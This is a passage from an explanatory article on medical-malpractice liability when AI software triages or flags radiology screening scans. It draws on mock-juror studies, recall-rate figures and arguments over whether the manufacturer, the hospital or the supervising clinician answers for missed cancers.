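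Data protection law makes a similar distinction. Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to refuse decisions made solely by automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect. It presumably wouldn't cover a filter that only reorders the queue. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies, regulators, manufacturers and patients to agree on the safety standards that would justify relaxing the ban in IR(ME)R.

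### What mock jurors thought of a missed finding

Courts have given little guidance on these cases so far, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment published in *NEJM AI* and led by Michael Bernstein, who also ran the experiment with sham AI labels on chest X-rays. More than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality, and they saw the radiologist as more culpable if AI had detected it. Bernstein warns that a radiologist who misses something the software correctly found could be in a worse legal position than one who misses it without using software.

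Jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the software had also missed the abnormality than when it had found it, according to Penn State, whose researchers worked on the project. Telling jurors how often the software was wrong also reduced perceived liability.

That last result matters because products differ so much in how often their flags are correct. Only about one in 122 of GEMINI's flags led to a cancer diagnosis, so a lawyer defending a member of its panel could fairly say that the flag the panel dismissed looked like nearly all the others. In Topff's study of lung clots, about four in five flags were correct, and a radiologist who ignored one would find it much harder to blame false alarms. Jurors told only that "the AI found it" could not tell these two cases apart.

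Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a test of whether the way a radiologist used AI software affected jurors' judgments of liability. Nearly 300 mock jurors, randomly divided into two groups, considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. With about 150 jurors in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-point difference would be roughly 11 to 33 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

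The patient suffered the same harm in both versions. Jurors may have taken the second review as a sign that the radiologist was careful, though the study did not test their reasons. Reading the scan before checking the software, as in PRAIM, might therefore protect radiologists legally as well as reducing automation bias. But AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second review would also reduce liability when the software misses the abnormality.

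### The pressure to accept alerts

A radiologist who knows these results has a reason to recall a patient whenever the software raises an alert. Recalling a healthy patient causes some worry and an extra test, but seldom leads to a lawsuit. If the radiologist dismisses an alert and the patient has cancer, the hospital will have a record of the correct alert.

GEMINI's figures show how much damage this could do. Its panel reviewed 1,345 flagged women and recalled 55. If the panel had recalled all of them to protect itself:

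- Recalls = about 487 from ordinary reading + 1,345 = 1,832
- Recall rate = 1,832 / 10,889 = 16.8%, instead of 5.0%

The panel might have found a few more cancers, but nearly 1,300 more women would have had further tests. PRAIM's radiologists could accept an alert with less serious consequences, because a consensus conference could still dismiss the case. The pressure would probably do the most harm in American screening, where one radiologist usually decides alone.

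Some pressure to take alerts seriously could be useful, since radiologists in Nishikawa's experiment ignored most of the older software's correct marks on missed cancers. The benefit to patients depends on how often the alerts are right, which is another reason for courts to hear evidence about error rates.

The legal incentive may also make a missing alert more dangerous. A radiologist who dismisses a suspicion because the software marked nothing can later point out that the software missed the cancer too. The mock jurors were more lenient in that situation.

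These studies are much better evidence of people's first reactions than of likely verdicts. The participants judged short invented cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Many claims settle before trial. In England and Germany, judges decide medical negligence cases, and they may react differently. It is also easier for a patient to argue a case about a missed brain bleed that caused immediate, permanent damage than one about a tumour found one screening round late, where the patient must show that the delay made the outcome worse. Hospitals could still use the results when choosing a workflow or deciding whether to settle, Brian Sheppard, a law professor on the team, told Radiology Business.

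### Who answers for a scan that nobody read

Nash and colleagues report that no established framework exists for deciding who is accountable for AI errors. The instructions for existing radiology software usually make the clinician who uses it responsible for every resulting decision. That rule seems hard to apply to a scan no clinician has opened.

The manufacturer is the most obvious alternative, because its software classified the scan as normal. It knows most about how the software fails, and it can fix a fault for every hospital at once. Vara's system also sets and monitors the threshold at each site, which gives the company some control over which scans go unread. But a missed cancer does not prove that the product was defective, because a filter that works exactly as certified will still miss some cancers.

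The hospital chose to leave the scans unread and benefits from the time saved, so there is a good argument that it should also bear the risk. It decides which patients' scans go through the filter and is responsible for connecting the software properly. Faults in that connection can be serious, as the unanalysed scans in Dublin showed. The argument is even stronger if a hospital uses a product outside its certificate, for example by leaving scans unread because of a Transpara score.

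However, small hospitals may not be able to check the software themselves. In its comments on the American petition, the American College of Radiology (2026) warned that weaker FDA review would shift responsibility for safety to hospitals and radiologists, who are not paid specifically to test or monitor AI. Most practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

A supervising clinician could be responsible for how the filter is used, including auditing it and deciding whether to stop using it. That would be fair if the clinician had the time, data and authority to do the job. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for each wrong result, because they had no chance to notice the disease, and blaming them, though convenient, would not make patients safer.

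Patients may struggle to win a case against any of the three. In ordinary negligence claims, much depends on whether a competent radiologist would have seen the abnormality. For most of the cancers in AITIC's unread scans, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the abnormality, so a defendant could argue that a human reader might well have missed it. The patient could reply that two radiologists would have read her scan under the old system, and one would have found her cancer.

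The manufacturer could therefore be responsible for faults in the software, the hospital for how it uses the filter, and the clinician for the supervision they control. A patient would still go without compensation if everyone had done their job and her cancer was one of the filter's expected misses. A programme that accepts a known number of such misses to save reading time could decide in advance to compensate these patients without requiring them to prove fault.
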